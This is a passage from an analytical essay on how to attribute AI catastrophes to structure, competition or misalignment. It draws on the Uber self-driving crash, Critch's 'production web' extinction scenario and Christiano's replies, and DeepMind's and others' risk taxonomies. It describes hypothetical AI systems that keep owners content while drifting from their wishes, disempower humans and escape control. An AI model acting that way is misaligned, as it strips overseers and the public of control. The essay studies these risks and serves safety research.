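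The but-for test can't settle who was right, because several different changes would probably have saved Herzberg. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice her and react. Volvo simulated the crash with its own emergency braking switched on, varying how Herzberg walked. The car avoided her in 17 of 20 versions and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. Uber simulated it with software from six months later, which recognised her 4.5 seconds before the original impact and stopped the car in time. Both companies had reason to like these results, and Volvo's simulation assumed perfect sensors. But a British research centre found on a test track that the standard Volvo would either avoid a dummy pedestrian or slow down a lot before hitting it.

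The Safety Board's recommendations also had little to do with the probable cause it chose. It made six, none of them to drivers: two to the federal road safety regulator, two to Arizona, one to an association of state vehicle agencies and one to Uber. Someone who read only the recommendations would think the answer was better rules for testing, although the probable cause implied that it was better drivers.

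### Zwetsloot and Dafoe's structural perspective

Zwetsloot and Dafoe used the crash to argue that too much was left out when people divided AI risks, as most did at the time, into misuse, where someone uses AI unethically, and accidents, where a system behaves in unintended ways. They write that these categories tend to focus people on only the last cause of a harm, either the person who misused the technology or the system that malfunctioned. People then consider a narrower set of remedies, such as ethical guidelines for engineers or punishment for culpable individuals. Acting on earlier causes may offer better chances to prevent the harm.

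Zwetsloot and Dafoe distinguish the perspectives by asking what would have to change to reduce the risk. For misuse, it is a malicious person's motives or access to the technology, and for accidents, it is an engineer's patience, competence or caution. In both cases, changing one agent could greatly reduce the risk. The structural perspective assumes that, in many situations, changing one agent would leave the risk about the same. Zwetsloot and Dafoe compare this to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask why the slope became so steep than what set the snow moving. A later forum post co-written by Whittlestone gives the practical reason that many different people could set off the avalanche, and stopping all of them is probably very hard.

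Influence runs in two directions, and in the first, AI changes the structure in which people act. Zwetsloot and Dafoe suggest, for example, that AI could help a state track another state's hidden nuclear missiles. The second state might then feel pressure to strike early in a crisis, before it lost its own missiles. AI would have raised the risk of nuclear war even if every AI system worked as intended, nobody misused one and the fighting involved no AI. They make a similar point about the First World War, which some historians blame partly on railway timetables that forced countries to mobilise quickly and all at once, even though the trains worked properly.

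In the second direction, the structure affects how people build and use AI. Military planners may know that autonomous weapons are prone to accidents and still feel forced to adopt them because an enemy's weapons react at machine speed. The two-laboratory case also belongs here, and Zwetsloot and Dafoe include the Uber crash as well. Within a country, legislatures, courts and regulators can change such incentives. Zwetsloot and Dafoe think this is much harder between countries, where no higher authority can enforce a solution.

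Taken as a single event, the crash fails their own test for a structural problem, because one attentive driver would probably have prevented it. But replacing Vasquez would have made much less difference to whether Uber's test programme sooner or later killed someone. People are bad at watching a machine that nearly always works, other operators had been caught using their phones, and hardly anyone was checking on them.

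### How well their account holds up

Zwetsloot and Dafoe wrote in February 2019, nine months before the Safety Board's final report, that the car detected Herzberg early enough for emergency braking to prevent the crash. They say engineers had turned the braking off because they feared an oversensitive system would make the car look bad next to competitors' cars. They add that the engineers felt pressure to impress a new chief executive, who was reportedly thinking of cutting the unit.

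The first claim blurs the difference between detecting an object and recognising it. The car detected an object 5.6 seconds before impact but did not predict a collision until 1.2 seconds before. The preliminary findings, summarised in Urbanism Next's *Preliminary Report Highway HWY18MH010*, already hinted at this. They put the need for emergency braking at 1.3 seconds before impact and described its purpose as mitigating a collision. So the early commentators who blamed the vision software were partly right. Zwetsloot and Dafoe's claim is much more plausible for the Volvo's own braking system, which the simulations suggest could have saved the pedestrian.

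Their account of the engineers' motives is less well supported. The NTSB attributes the pause in emergency braking to worries about false alarms, and the disabled Volvo system to technical conflicts. It doesn't mention competitors or careers. The claim about pressure seems to come from a 2018 Business Insider investigation, based on internal documents and interviews with seven current and former employees. The employees said the unit's leaders feared that the new chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi, would shut it down, and wanted to impress him with a smooth demonstration ride. In November 2017 a product manager's document set a target of at most one "bad experience" per ride for a big public demonstration. Two days later, engineers announced by email that they were turning off the car's ability to brake or swerve hard in an emergency.

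The timing looks bad, but the email gave safety as the reason. The engineers wrote that sudden manoeuvres could endanger other road users, so it was better to rely on the safety driver. One employee pointed out that gentler responses might also make the ride smoother. That remark makes mixed motives likely, but it is not evidence that the engineers feared looking bad beside competitors. A commenter on Whittlestone's post thought the engineers must have realised they were putting appearances ahead of safety, but the email suggests that at least some of them believed, or had convinced themselves, that they were making the car safer.

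The evidence of competitive pressure is stronger for the decision to remove the second operator. Uber told the NTSB that this allowed it to run more test vehicles, and that a new tablet had made the operators' work simple enough for one person. According to Business Insider, the change let Uber log more miles without hiring twice as many drivers, at a time when the industry treated miles driven without human help as a measure of progress. Uber later said that some of its measures had created "perverse incentives". Uber was also behind its competitors. Fortune (2018) described leaked documents from 2017 showing that humans had to take over from Uber's system far more often than from others. However, Uber might have removed the second operator to save on wages even if it had no rivals.

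The conflict between Uber's system and the Volvo's was real, but Uber fixed it within nine months of the crash, which is the most interesting detail for the two-laboratory case. By December 2018 it had changed its radars' frequency and worked out with Volvo which system's braking commands should take priority, so the Volvo's emergency braking could stay on. In the earlier notation, the work needed, *n*, was small, and the work Uber did before the crash, *r*, was even smaller. To blame the race, one would also have to show that *c*, the work Uber would have done without rivals, was at least *n*, and neither the official report nor the leaks show that. The NTSB found that Uber had no safety division and that its head of operations, who had no experience in safety management, doubled as safety manager, so the company may have been careless even without rivals.

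Zwetsloot and Dafoe's broader point still holds after these corrections. The Safety Board also looked well beyond the last step in the causal chain, to Uber's safety culture and Arizona's failure to regulate. But these structural causes are different from competition, and the official report contains much stronger evidence for them.

### Why people pick one cause

The crash had many but-for causes, yet the official finding and the criminal case both focused on the driver. This may be partly because of how people ordinarily choose which cause to name. In *Cause and Norm* (2009), the philosophers Christopher Hitchcock and Joshua Knobe discuss an experiment about a receptionist's pens. Administrative assistants are allowed to take the pens, but professors are supposed to buy their own. One morning an assistant and a professor each take one, and later the receptionist has no pen to write down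 an important message. Both acts contributed equally to the shortage, but participants were much more willing to say that the professor had caused the problem.

To test whether people just wanted to blame the professor, Hitchcock and Knobe used a story with nobody to blame, in which a machine short-circuits if two wires touch its battery at the same time. Only one of the wires is supposed to touch the battery, and people said the other one caused the short circuit. In another story, this time with a good outcome, a doctor and a pharmacist both approve a drug, the doctor against hospital policy, and the patient recovers. People said the doctor was more of a cause of the recovery. Hitchcock and Knobe conclude that people look for the factor that departs from a norm, which can be a moral rule, a policy or the way something is meant to work. It is easier to imagine such a factor having been different,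 and it is often a sensible place to intervene.

On this account, it is no surprise that the Safety Board ranked Vasquez first. She had broken company policy, and Arizona law forbids people to watch television while driving. Herzberg had also broken the law by crossing where she did. It was harder to find a rule that Uber's decisions had broken. Disabling the Volvo's emergency braking violated no federal standard, and Arizona did not require companies to apply before testing a car with a person inside. The Board's ranking fits the pattern, but this doesn't mean the Board reasoned like the participants in a psychology experiment.

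One person's violation can also make other causes seem weaker. In *Causal Superseding* (2015), Jonathan Kominsky and colleagues describe a game that Alex wins only if a coin lands heads and two dice add up to more than a certain number. That number is 2 in one version, which the dice almost always beat, and 11 in another, which they rarely do. Alex wins in both versions, but people were less inclined to say that he won because of the coin when the dice had to total more than 11. Similarly, in stories where one person broke a rule, other people's acts seemed less causal. In another experiment, the effect disappeared if either person's act would have been enough alone. A driver watching television may likewise draw attention away from the company that left her alone in the car.

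Thomas Icard, Kominsky and Knobe turned this into a formula in *Normality and Actual Causal Strength* (2017). They suggest that people imagine alternatives to what happened, and imagine normal ones more often. Let *p* measure how normal the factor in question seems, from 0 to 1, and let *q* do the same for a second factor. People imagine the first factor absent with probability 1 − *p*, and ask whether the outcome would still have happened. They imagine it present with probability *p*, and ask whether it would have been enough. If the outcome needed both factors, the first factor's causal strength is

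(1 − *p*) + *pq*.

The first term reflects that the outcome never occurs without the factor. The second reflects that the factor is enough to produce the outcome only when the other factor is also present. A factor therefore seems more causal when it is abnormal, and less causal when the other factor is abnormal.

If either factor would have been enough, the formula gives just *p*, so an abnormal factor should seem less causal. To test this odd prediction, the researchers told people about two colleagues who set off a motion detector by arriving at the same time. When the detector needed both of them, people thought a colleague who had been told to stay away was more of a cause than one who was allowed to be there. When either colleague alone would have set it off, people thought the one who had been told to stay away was less of a cause.

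### When cutting corners is normal

The same formula can apply to a catastrophe that needed both a rushed laboratory and a hard alignment problem. Suppose observers give the hard problem a normality of 0.5. The values are invented to illustrate what happens as skipping safety work goes from unusual to routine.

| How normal it seems to skip safety work | Causal strength of skipping it | Causal strength of the hard problem |
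| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 0.95 | 0.55 |
| 0.9 | 0.55 | 0.95 |

The laboratory's conduct and the technical problem are the same in both rows. Only the industry's habits differ, yet the apparent main cause switches from the rush to misalignment. If most laboratories skip the second year of work, observers may stop mentioning the omission and ask instead what was wrong with the one system that failed. That would be perverse, because skipping the work does the most damage when every laboratory does it.

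This prediction comes from small, artificial stories, and the pen experiment itself gives one reason to doubt it. The professors in that story took pens all the time, despite repeated reminders that they weren't supposed to, and people still picked the professor as the cause. Apparently a common practice can still stand out if there is a clear rule against it. Arizona had no such rule for self-driving cars, even after Herzberg's death. When the NTSB published its report in November 2019, other companies could still test their cars there the same way Uber had.

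## The production web: Critch and Christiano on what went wrong

Replacing the driver would have left Uber's test programme as careless as before. The AI researcher Andrew Critch took this reasoning much further in a March 2021 post, *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*. The post describes a fictional catastrophe in which replacing any one company or AI system would make almost no difference. Paul Christiano, a prominent alignment researcher, replied in the comments that the systems in the story seemed misaligned in the ordinary way.

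### How the story goes

In Critch's scenario, technology companies start selling AI tools that recommend business decisions, and the tools soon manage staff directly. Companies that don't use them fall behind, so nearly every industry adopts them. The most automated companies negotiate faster and more creatively than the rest, and they increasingly trade with one another in materials, property, construction and utilities. Critch calls this network the production web. Eventually it can run without input from outside companies, and machines replace most of its human workers, who leave with generous retirement packages.

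At first this goes very well for people. Goods are plentiful and cheap, which makes it hard to bring a legal case against the companies, because antitrust policy is based on harm to consumers. The companies switch to digital currencies because banks are too slow, and regulators lose the paper trail. Even board members can't tell whether their own companies are serving people or merely appeasing them.

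By the time everyone agrees that the companies' goals are incompatible with human survival, no one can stop the companies, because their facilities are too well defended and people depend on them too much. The companies gradually use up or destroy resources that people need and machines don't, such as farmland, drinking water and oxygen, until humans die out.

No system rebels. Critch loosely describes each company's goal as "maximizing production", but adds that the real goals are opaque networks of parameters, which developers trained to produce good business results in the early days of the software. Much of the later argument was about that detail.

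### A process that doesn't depend on who carries it out

Critch tells several versions of the story, all of which end in extinction. In one, software replaces engineers before managers. In another, banks automate too, and regulators demand detailed reports from the companies. But some countries attract business with looser rules and their economies boom, so the stricter countries either relax their own rules or lose influence. In the fastest version, automated organisations that trade in a new digital currency are covering the Earth with factories by the second year.

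Critch calls what they have in common a robust agent-agnostic process. It is robust because it tends to continue when someone interferes with one participant, and agent-agnostic because different participants can fill the same roles. His example is a group walking to a restaurant. If one person gets distracted, the others keep going and that person catches up, and it doesn't much matter who is in front. It can even be easier to dissuade the whole group from going than to dissuade one member. Thomas Krendl Gilbert, who helped with the concept, wrote in a comment that in such processes, roles like producer and consumer explain the outcome better than the choices of particular firms.

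In the production web, competitive pressure keeps the process going. Companies that automate slowly lose business to faster ones, no matter which company moves first or which jobs are automated first. Critch gives a race to the bottom on AI safety standards as another example.

Critch writes that if the story came true, people could say either that many agents destroyed humanity together, with none of them primarily responsible, or that competitive pressure did it by gradually excluding humans from control of the world. He thinks these explanations are compatible, like chemical and biological descriptions of the same body. The first suggests giving every system a strong preference against human extinction, while the second suggests reducing the pressure to compete. He considers both remedies valuable and "arguably necessary".

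All the versions depend on fierce competition. One reviewer, who admired the post, objected that it assumes much of the economy always makes the most efficient change available. Real companies can stay inefficient for a long time, and customers can turn against automation. This criticism is fair, although inefficiency and customer resistance may only slow the process.

### Christiano's objection

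Christiano asked why a company would maximise production if its AI systems were aligned with its shareholders. An aligned company would also automate, join the network of trade and produce as efficiently as it could, but it would do so to get its shareholders something they wanted. He argued that competition pushes companies to produce and invest but doesn't determine what anyone does with the proceeds. He also wondered why systems that could build factories and supply electricity wouldn't work as hard to secure food and oxygen when their owners were running out.

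He also expected aligned systems to speak up. An aligned AI chief executive would explain the situation to its board and ask for help avoiding a disaster. People, or aligned machines acting for them, would try to arrange treaties to prevent the wars that competition might otherwise cause.

Carl Shulman, another researcher in the discussion, developed this point by arguing that AI advisers aligned well enough not to lie about a coming extermination would tell the leaders of the major powers that they were going to die along with everyone else. Those powers are few enough to bargain with one another and strong enough to force companies to slow down. Shulman thought their motive would be closer to the fear that has so far prevented nuclear war than to the weaker motives behind climate policy.

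Critch answered that alignment comes in degrees. He imagined a board that holds regular meetings to check that its AI chief executive is doing what the board wants. The meetings slow the company down, so the board tells the system to act without them. The system may warn that its decisions will then match the board's wishes less closely, but the board tells it to go ahead. Every board wishes the others would stop doing this, but they fail to negotiate a deal. Critch also warned against treating "almost perfectly aligned" as "aligned", because small losses compound. For example, 0.9999 multiplied by itself a million times is practically zero.

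Christiano thought this system was plainly misaligned. He wrote that a system that keeps its owners happy with each decision while drifting further from what they want is a "central example of what we are trying to avert with alignment research".

That seems right if the system can predict where the drift leads and continues anyway. It is less clearly right if the system gives an honest warning and the board knowingly accepts the risk. The system is then doing what its owners told it to, and the explanation lies more with the board and the competition it faces.

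They also disagreed about how much it costs a company to care about people. Christiano thought the cost was tiny. Someone who saved 95 percent of their income in a world where the average was 99 percent would, he estimated, lose only about half of their share of the world while the economy grew 10,000-fold. (If wealth grows in proportion to the savings rate, the loss is closer to a third, which helps his case.)

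Critch agreed that supporting humans would take few resources in the long run, but he worried about the early years. Suppose two cultures want to preserve human values, and a subculture in one of them starts to put efficiency first. That culture pulls ahead, so the other copies it. The efficient parts of both cultures then cooperate easily, because they share a simple goal, and together they overwhelm the cultures they came from.

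Christiano asked for an example of this cooperation. He saw no reason for competition to favour sharing, since American manufacturers who gave Chinese rivals their methods for free would do worse than those who sold their methods. Critch replied that two automated monopolies might agree to charge each other less if both gained. This answer is weak because it shows only that automated companies could make deals, not why they would be better at it than the people and governments with an interest in stopping them.

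### Two tests

A week after Critch's post, Christiano published *Another (outer) alignment failure story*, which he called similar to Critch's "in many ways". Rohin Shah summarised both for his newsletter and noted that, although the stories were much alike, Critch's presented the catastrophe mainly as a failure of coordination and Christiano's as a failure of alignment. Shah later debated such labels with Krueger.

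Two counterfactual tests help separate the real disagreement from differences in labeling. We can suppose that every system is aligned while the competition continues (the alignment test), or that the competition is removed while the systems stay as they are (the competition test). The table shows whether the comments seem to imply that the catastrophe would still happen in each case.

| Change to the story | Critch | Christiano |
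| --- | --- | --- |
| Each system keeps its owners content, and competition continues | Catastrophe still likely | Catastrophe still possible, because these systems are misaligned |
| Each system serves what its owners really want, and competition continues | Much less likely | Very unlikely |
| Competition ends, and the systems stay as they are | Much less likely | Probably less likely, but still a danger |

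The alignment test takes up two rows because Critch and Christiano use the word "alignment" differently. Critch expects companies to release systems once they are reliable enough to give each owner an advantage, and he thinks such systems could still collectively destroy everyone. Christiano doesn't count those systems as aligned. He wrote that the story "is risky precisely to the extent that these systems are misaligned".

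They are much closer under a stricter standard of alignment. Shah wrote that the catastrophe would no longer seem very plausible if either the alignment failure or the coordination failure were gone or much less severe. Critch agreed, and later put his own view as "Failing to cooperate on alignment is the problem". On this reading, both failures are but-for causes, and they interact as smoking and asbestos do.

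Christiano's answer to the competition test is less clear. He accepted that the ability to coordinate is a critical factor in almost any story about human extinction. But he thought many customers would be reasonably happy with misaligned systems that only appeared to do a good job, and these systems could be dangerous even without pressure from rivals to hurry.

Most of the remaining disagreement is about facts. Christiano's position depends on human values taking few resources to preserve and on owners acting on good advice. Critch's depends on companies losing out to competitors after even small delays, and on boards and governments failing to agree in time. Nobody has observed an economy run by AI, so there is little evidence for either view. Shulman's comparison with nuclear weapons supports Christiano's view, but only a few governments have those weapons, while the production web involves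 many companies, each giving up control in steps that look harmless.

They also disagreed about what companies will do on their own. Critch argued that trillion-dollar companies already have strong reasons to make their systems do what they want, so a new researcher would usually do more good by working on cooperation than on alignment. Christiano replied that few people were working on alignment at the time, and that the field would be hard to expand quickly if AI progressed fast.

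The choice of label also affects how much risk is attributed to each cause. Critch gave at least a 10 percent chance to human extinction through rival cultures gradually giving up control of their technology, and at most about 3 percent to a single system or group taking over the world. Shulman could have accepted these numbers and counted much of the 10 percent as misalignment risk, because he believed that reasonably good alignment would remove most of the risk, even in scenarios with many competing systems. The two figures therefore can't be read as a comparison of competition with misalignment. Shulman also named competitive pressure as the main reason anyone would give badly aligned systems enough freedom to cause a catastrophe.

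### The two laboratories again

The alignment test is easier to apply to the two-laboratory case. If the race continued but the released system were perfectly aligned, there would be no catastrophe. The actual system acted against its developers' intentions, and the harm did not depend on anyone telling it to skip a meeting or accept a bad trade-off. Critch and Christiano would have no reason to disagree about whether it was misaligned.

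The result of the competition test depends on when the race ends. If it ends after the first year of safety work, the laboratory does the second year and the system is aligned. If it ends on the day of the release, the system is already misaligned and still causes the catastrophe. So "keeping alignment fixed" could mean keeping the difficulty of the problem the same, in which case ending the race prevents the catastrophe, or keeping the finished system the same, in which case it doesn't.

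The race between the laboratories does all its harm by leaving a system misaligned, so perfect alignment would prevent that harm completely. In Critch's production web, competition continues to do harm after the systems are in use, because it changes what their owners ask of them. Ending the competition could therefore still help at that stage, for example by letting boards bring back their meetings, at least until people lose the power to intervene.

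The race between the laboratories is also agent-agnostic. If either laboratory were replaced with another that was just as afraid of losing, the outcome would probably be the same. But perfect alignment would have prevented the catastrophe, so a process can be agent-agnostic and still depend on misalignment. Critch and Christiano partly talk past each other, because Critch's claim that aligning "this or that" system would not be enough is compatible with Christiano's view that aligning all of them would be.

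### When alignment may not be enough

A catastrophe has to survive the alignment test to be structural without also being a misalignment catastrophe. One commenter tried to build an example from another of Critch's stories, in which two countries threaten each other with automatic retaliation and a malfunction starts a war. In the commenter's version, both countries have military AI systems that are mostly aligned but bad at bargaining. The systems honestly recommend hair-trigger threats, both governments agree, and the war moves too fast for anyone to stop it. Shulman doubted that leaders would irreversibly hand over such decisions to systems so poor at predicting the result. The example also relies on incompetent systems, so better AI might prevent the war even if the rivalry continued.

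Kulveit and colleagues later made a broader argument, which doesn't require a war or a malfunction. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), they argue that even incremental progress in AI could cause an existential catastrophe by eroding human influence over the systems society depends on. They think current trends and incentives could lead to this without a sudden leap in AI capabilities or any openly hostile AI. For example, a government that raised most of its revenue from automated companies would have less reason to care what its citizens wanted. Kulveit and colleagues call for international coordination, comprehensive regulation and major changes in society, as well as more research.

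They answer the alignment test by saying that the harm could still occur, at least if "aligned" only means "not openly hostile". Christiano's standard is higher. He could reply that a system isn't aligned with its owners if it helps to strip them of influence in a way they would object to if they understood it. This reply works less well for people who own no such systems, because an AI can serve its owner faithfully while making everyone else powerless. Aligning it more closely with its owner would not help those people.

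*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises this kind of scenario, including the one by Kulveit and colleagues, for assuming that AI progress continues uninterrupted while people gradually lose power. The assumption needs defending, because advanced AI depends on chip factories, electricity, investment and fairly stable governments, and an upheaval big enough to push people out of the economy might disrupt those too. Critch's production web avoids this problem only because he stipulates that it can supply itself. If progress did stall, people would have more time to regain control, which would make gradual disempowerment less likely but would not make it a misalignment risk.

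## Google DeepMind's four risk areas and rival classifications

Critch and Christiano could continue their research without settling on a label, but an AI company has to settle on one, at least roughly, when it decides which dangers its safety team will work on. Google DeepMind gave its answer in the April 2025 paper *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, a plan for preventing severe harm from AI systems that match the top 1 percent of skilled adults at a wide range of non-physical tasks. Two of its 30 authors already knew the dispute well. Rohin Shah, the first author, had debated the labels with Krueger, and Allan Dafoe had co-written the essay on the structural perspective.

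### Four areas, grouped by remedy

Google DeepMind divides AI risks into misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risks. In misuse, a user deliberately gets the system to cause harm against the developer's wishes. In misalignment, the system knowingly causes harm that its developer did not want. A mistake is harm that the system did not know it would cause, as when an AI running a power grid overloads a line because it doesn't know the line needs maintenance. Structural risks come from the interaction of several people, organisations or AI systems.

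Each area groups dangers that call for similar defences. A malicious user and a hostile AI might do the same damage, but restricting access helps most against the user, while better training and close monitoring are needed against the AI. Google DeepMind warns that the areas are "not a categorization", because they overlap and don't cover everything. In a mixed case, it would start with the defences for each area involved.

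The boundaries still matter, because the plan covers only misuse and misalignment. DeepMind leaves out mistakes because it expects ordinary safety engineering to prevent most severe ones, and structural risks because they often need new norms or institutions, which one developer can't easily supply. The safety team is therefore responsible for the two-laboratory case if it counts as misalignment, but not if it is only structural.

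### What counts as misalignment

Google DeepMind defines "knowingly" loosely enough that a system need not be aware of doing wrong. A system's behaviour is misaligned if its outputs cause harm for "intrinsic reasons" that its designers would not endorse. An intrinsic reason is a factor that the system could in principle predict, so it must be present in the system or its training. A reason qualifies if researchers could train a probe, a simple tool that reads a model's internal activity, to detect it, even if the system can't put it into words.

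By this standard, a system that marks down loan applicants from minority groups is misaligned, because some part of it responds to their protected status. So is a stock-trading system that learned in training to commit fraud without getting caught, even if it now "honestly believes" its trades are legitimate. But if a chatbot jokes about death to a user at a funeral, and nobody has told it about the funeral, the harm counts as a mistake because its cause lies in the surroundings.

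The two-laboratory case fits this definition because the missing year of safety work left a flaw in the system, and the flaw led to the catastrophe. However, according to Google DeepMind, examining the model is enough to assess misalignment, whereas the other three areas require a look at the wider context. The race may therefore explain where the flaw came from, but it doesn't affect whether the system counts as misaligned. Two systems with the same flaw are equally misaligned, even if one came from a rushed laboratory and the other from an unhurried one that used a bad method.

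### Two descriptions of structural risk

The plan describes structural risk in two ways that don't match. In the summary, a harm is structural if changing one person's behaviour, one system's alignment or one system's safety controls would not have prevented it. Section 4.4 instead describes structural risks as harms that no human or AI intends, with causes that develop slowly enough to leave plenty of time, in principle, to counteract them.

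The two descriptions often agree. One of the plan's examples is a gradual loss of human control as AI systems take over political and economic responsibilities. It fits both descriptions because it happens slowly, nobody has to intend it, and realigning one system wouldn't stop it. In another example, society's values could become fixed if everyone relied on the same AI assistant for important moral decisions. This is also slow and unintended, so it fits the second description, but it doesn't fit the first because the assistant's developer could probably prevent it by changing one system.

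The two-laboratory case can produce the opposite result when the rivals are far apart. The leading laboratory might rush because it fears a rival that is actually years behind and has ample time to finish its own safety work. Aligning the leader's system would then have prevented the catastrophe, so the case counts as misalignment, not structural risk, under either description.

In another version, several rivals have equally flawed systems ready to release. Under the first description, the catastrophe is structural, as it was with the rival that is a month behind, although the system that caused it is as misaligned as before. Under the second description, it is still not structural. The race built up slowly and governments had time to act, but an AI system knowingly caused the harm, and Section 4.4 uses that criterion to separate misalignment from structural risks.

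Real cases would mostly fall between these versions, because nobody can be sure what a rival would have done. Suppose that if the leader's system had been safe, each rival would have had an independent 30 percent chance of causing the same catastrophe. Aligning the leader's system would then leave a 30 percent risk with one rival, about 66 percent with three, and about 97 percent with ten. The catastrophe becomes more structural as rivals join, with no natural threshold at which it starts to count as structural.

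The phrase "one person's behaviour" causes another problem. If a president could have ordered every laboratory to do the second year of work, changing one person's behaviour would have prevented the catastrophe. The case would then not count as structural under the first description, even though the laboratories faced the same pressure. The description works better if the "one person" has to be somebody inside the race.

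A diagram in the plan describes structural risks in a third way, as harms where "no single agent is at fault". This could mean that nobody is at fault or that several agents are. The second reading fits a case where several laboratories each knowingly skipped half the safety work, though the laboratories would presumably prefer the first because it doesn't blame them.

None of the examples in Section 4.4 is a race between AI developers. The paper does mention competition elsewhere, but as something that makes other dangers worse. It calls for shared standards partly to avoid a race to the bottom on safety, and it raises the concern that competitive pressure could lead armed forces to use AI where a mistake would be catastrophic.

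### Sorting by source, accountability or outcome

*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, by Dan Hendrycks, Mantas Mazeika and Thomas Woodside, treats an AI race as a separate source of risk. Its four sources are malicious use (an intentional cause), an AI race (environmental or structural), organisational risks (accidental) and rogue AIs (internal). The paper calls all four "proximate causes", but a race usually comes near the start of the causal chain, so the term can't mean the last step before the harm here.

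The paper also describes a scenario very close to the two-laboratory case, in which an intense race and a poor safety culture lead a research team to mistake advances in capability for advances in safety. More capable models arrive sooner, which leaves less time to learn how to control them and adds to the competitive pressure. Eventually somebody releases a powerful system and loses control of it. The scenario involves three of the four sources, and the paper doesn't single out one as the cause.

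When it discusses past disasters, though, "An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks" does favour competition as the explanation. Ford designed and built the Pinto in a hurry while foreign carmakers were taking its customers, and put the fuel tank where it could explode in a rear-end collision. Boeing rushed out an updated aircraft to compete with Airbus, and two crashes killed 346 people. An engineer might have classified these disasters as failures of fuel tank design and flight software instead. Attributing a disaster to competition doesn't have to excuse the company, since a jury still found Ford liable.

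The "organisational risks" heading is a reminder that a laboratory can fail without pressure from rivals. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (2026) goes further and argues that organisations can complete every safety process and still drift toward failure. As in the Uber case, evidence that an organisation was careless does not by itself show that it was racing.

A different approach is to start with who is accountable. Critch and Russell (2023), in *TASRA*, do this with a series of yes-or-no questions. (This is the same Critch who wrote the production web story; Stuart Russell is a computer scientist at Berkeley.) If no unified group, such as a company or an army, is primarily accountable for the technology, the harm is Type 1, "diffusion of responsibility". If there is such a group, the type depends on what it expected and intended:

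- Type 2: it did not expect a major effect on society.
- Type 3: it expected a major effect but no substantial risk.
- Type 4: it anticipated harm but did not intend it, which Critch and Russell call "willful indifference".
- Types 5 and 6: criminals or states intended the harm.

Critch and Russell do not list misalignment as a type, but they discuss the alignment of a single system mainly under Type 3. The two-laboratory case looks like Type 4, because the laboratory knew that its system needed two years of work and released it after one. The label "indifference" poorly describes people who would have done the second year of work if they had no rival, but they did knowingly take the risk.

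A more serious problem is that the line between Types 3 and 4 depends on what the developer expected. If the directors had convinced themselves that one year was enough, the same release would be Type 3, "worse than expected". A laboratory could get the milder label by not running the tests that would have alarmed it. Anyone using this scheme to assign blame would need to ask what the developer should have expected, as Chockler and Halpern suggested for their own measure.

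The type stays the same if rivals are only ready to release their own systems, because one identifiable laboratory still built the system that did the harm. If several laboratories released flawed systems together, no one would be uniquely accountable, and the case would move to Type 1. It seems odd that a catastrophe would change from "willful" to "diffuse" because more companies behaved recklessly.

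Critch and Russell also classify the production web as Type 1. Their version describes the companies' objectives as "misaligned" with human well-being, a word Christiano had insisted on two years earlier. Because misalignment isn't one of the types, they can use the word without giving up Critch's view that the main problem is spread across many companies.

A third approach sorts risks by what happens, regardless of cause. Bengio and colleagues classify loss of control as a malfunction and reserve the systemic category for effects on jobs and human autonomy. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) quotes their definition of loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. Intentions, training and rivals aren't part of the definition, so both versions of the two-laboratory case count as malfunctions.

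This makes loss of control a broad category. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) includes cases where AI systems actively undermine human control and cases where people passively give it up, and it mentions the gradual, systemic route that Kulveit and colleagues described. Critch's and Christiano's stories would both qualify. But "malfunction" is a strange heading for the gradual route, because every machine might work as intended.

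### The race as an amplifier

*The AI Risk Spectrum* has three main categories: misuse, misalignment and systemic risks. It treats race dynamics as a "risk amplifier" that makes all three worse. A race can give malicious users dangerous capabilities before security is ready, and it can push AI into essential infrastructure before society adapts. It can also leave less time for alignment research and testing, making developers more likely to release misaligned systems. This last effect matches the two-laboratory case almost exactly, so the scheme would classify that case as misalignment amplified by a race.

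Markov Grey and Charbel-Raphael Segerie, who wrote the chapter, also explain why competition doesn't always have this effect. Drug companies compete fiercely to be first to market, but they rarely race to the bottom on safety, because regulators can reject an inadequately tested drug and injured patients can sue. In the earlier notation, these rules keep *r*, the work a company does when it has rivals, close to *n*, the work the product needs, so a race is dangerous only when companies can gain by skipping the work.

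An amplifier is the same thing as a risk factor. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) describes a similar distinction that systems safety specialists make between losses, the outcomes people want to avoid, and hazards, the conditions that can lead to them. In these terms, the catastrophe is a loss and the race is a hazard. The misaligned system is also a hazard, because it harms nobody while it is well contained. Calling misalignment a risk and the race only a risk factor is therefore a choice that logic does not require.

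A reasonable argument for the choice is that misalignment leads to a fairly specific kind of catastrophe, in which an AI system acts against its developers' wishes, while a race can contribute to many kinds. The choice also makes counting easier. The analyst in the earlier ranking example could list 9 percent for misalignment and 2 percent for war, for the correct total of 11, and note separately that 8 of those points involve a race.

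In both versions of the two-laboratory case, the laboratory that released its system had rushed because it feared a rival.

| Scheme | Rival is years behind | Several rivals are ready to release |
| --- | --- | --- |
| *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, first description | Misalignment | Misalignment and structural |
| The same plan, Section 4.4 | Misalignment | Misalignment |
| *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* | AI race and rogue AIs | AI race and rogue AIs |
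| Critch and Russell | Type 4 | Type 4, or Type 1 if several release together |
| Bengio and colleagues | Malfunction | Malfunction |
| *The AI Risk Spectrum* | Misalignment, amplified by a race | Misalignment, amplified by a race |

Only the top row changes just because the rivals are ready. The released system is the same in both columns, but the change is useful because it shows whether fixing one system would have been enough.

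### Is "structural" a kind of risk at all?

Sam Clarke and Jess Whittlestone, who have both worked on AI governance, think much of the confusion comes from treating structure as a category of risk rather than a perspective on risk. Incentives can also contribute to misuse or accidents, so there is no fixed list of structural risks. If structure is only a perspective, they argue, it makes no sense to ask what proportion of existential risk from AI is structural or how much priority "structural risk" should get.

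They suggest asking instead how important structural causes are for a particular risk, or how much changing people's incentives would reduce that risk compared with other measures. The second question is close to asking for an attributable share. It can have a good answer when the structural cause is a race, as in the earlier example with a hard alignment problem.

For structure in general, though, Clarke and Whittlestone seem right. A race can end, but a laboratory with no rivals still has investors, deadlines and staff who want their work released. Nobody can say how much risk would remain without any incentives, because no such world is possible to compare with ours.

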